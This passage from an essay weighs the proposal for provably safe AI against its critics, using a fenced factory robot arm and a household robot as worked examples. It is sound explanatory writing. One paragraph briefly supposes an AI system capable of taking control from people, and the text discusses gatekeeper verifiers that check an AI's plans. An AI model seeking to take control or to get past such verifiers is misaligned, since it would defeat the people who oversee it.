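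As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's 2023 proposal starts with hardware, where sensors, memory and processors come with proofs that they meet their specifications, including a protocol that reveals tampering. Larger systems would then combine these parts. The possible early products don't require a model of society. They include AI chips that work only in permitted places or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

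AI could also do much of the work. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a program that studied a neural network trained to add numbers, wrote equivalent Python code, and proved in the verification language Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. He calls it a toy example. Addition has an exact definition and involves no external environment, so the example shows how to replace an opaque program with a provable one, but not how to obtain a world model. The invariants that language models have found for KeYmaera X don't show this either, because they all concerned systems whose equations were given.

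Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system dangerous enough to take control from people would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But being able to plan does not quite imply being able to prove safety. A planner needs only one route to success and can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every relevant side effect in advance, including those the planner had no reason to predict.

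### The case that the model is missing

Critics think better provers would not solve the main problem. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he expects that it would be very difficult to measure the starting conditions accurately enough. For example, engineers formally verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software had no design errors, but they had no proof about the landing itself, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

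Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes the point more sharply in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says a world model only shifts the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues fairly point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. But Hatfield-Dodds is asking for evidence that the assumptions are true, and making them explicit doesn't provide it.

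His other objection, that models with billions of parameters are far too large to verify, does not apply to the gatekeeper version of the proposal, in which the verifier checks a proposed plan rather than the network that produced it.

The two sides often use the same name for different tasks. A DNA synthesiser can refuse every sequence on a fixed list by comparing strings, and proving that its software does so requires no biology. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose screening out any sequence that could help produce a pathogen or toxic substance. Hatfield-Dodds says a similar idea would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since the function of much human RNA is unknown. He is right about the open-ended version, but his objection doesn't apply to the fixed list. However, string comparison cannot determine which variants of a listed sequence are still dangerous, and a sequence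 of 1,000 bases has about 4.5 million variants with exactly two changes.

More recent work on world models supports the critics on one point. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey that cites 163 works, concludes that accurate prediction alone doesn't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions, and later updates can preserve those errors. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a certifiable system needs a tractable theory of its whole performance. Its world model would have to cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one, and would have to be built from symbolic AI or conventional software rather than neural networks. That requirement would rule out Genie 3 and GraphCast, which are neural networks, and nobody has a hand-written replacement with a comparable range.

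### A robot behind a fence

Suppose a robot arm in a fenced factory cell must never touch a person while it is moving. A sensor cuts the motors when someone opens the gate. If the arm stops within 0.6 seconds of the gate opening and nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, a person can get at most 1.2 metres into the cell before the arm stops. The requirement therefore holds if the gate is more than 1.2 metres beyond the arm's reach.

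This proof assumes nothing about the person's thoughts or the AI controller's objective. It models the person as a point that can move in any direction up to a maximum speed, and the controller can be any neural network that can't override the brake. The proof holds for an unlimited number of shifts, but it still needs a bound on the stopping time. A seven-joint arm has 14 state variables, about as many as the largest nonlinear benchmark, and braking takes less than a second.

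The model leaves out some hazards. The arm might throw something over the fence. If it never releases an object above 2 metres or faster than 3 metres per second, the object cannot rise above 2.46 metres, so a 2.5-metre fence is high enough. Someone might run through the gate at 6 metres per second, which raises the required distance to 3.6 metres. Someone might already be inside when the gate closes, so the cell needs another sensor or a restart button that a person can press only from outside.

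Sensors can also fail. If each of two sensors misses one opening in 10,000 and they fail independently, both miss the same opening once in 100 million. That calculation doesn't hold if the sensors share a power supply, but engineers can inspect a power supply, and they can add each newly discovered hazard to the model as another simple bound. The proponents are right that a crude model is enough for this task, because the fence keeps the complicated parts of the world out.

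### The same arm in a home

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a household robot that should clean, tidy, fetch things, adapt to each person's needs, and ensure that no harm comes to humans. Their sketch of its world model includes the variety of homes and the robot's own constraints. It omits the behaviour and health of the people living there, even though the specification depends on both.

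The factory rule doesn't work in a home. A person who can move at 2 metres per second can cross a four-metre room in two seconds, and a robot that stops whenever someone comes within 1.2 metres can't hand over a cup. Designers can instead allow contact and limit its force. With weak enough motors and soft covers, they may be able to prove that the arm never presses on anyone harder than a chosen limit, whatever the person does, and that guarantee would still hold in a home.

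A limit on speed or force doesn't cover harm caused through objects or advice. The robot could leave a box on the stairs, and someone could trip over it an hour later. If the model allows a person to walk anywhere, it also allows them to trip over anything, so only plans that leave the floor clear will pass. A designer can make that a rule too. But when the robot brings an elderly person their pills, no limit on speed or force captures whether two medicines are safe together for that patient. To check that, the verifier would need medical knowledge, the patient's history and a correct reading of the label.

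The backup controller also loses its main advantage, which is that stopping is always safe in the factory. A robot that is halfway through lifting someone out of a chair can't freeze or let go, so its backup has to finish the movement safely, and that depends on the person's weight, strength and balance. A looser model of the person doesn't help, because if it allows them to shift their weight in any direction at any moment, the verifier may be unable to prove any lifting motion safe.

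In the home, the critics are right about the requirement as Dalrymple and colleagues state it. One can still prove a growing list of specific limits on force, speed, places and objects, and each may prevent injuries. But proving "no harm" would also require showing that the list leaves out nothing important. Faster computers and better theorem provers can't show that from the equations they are given.
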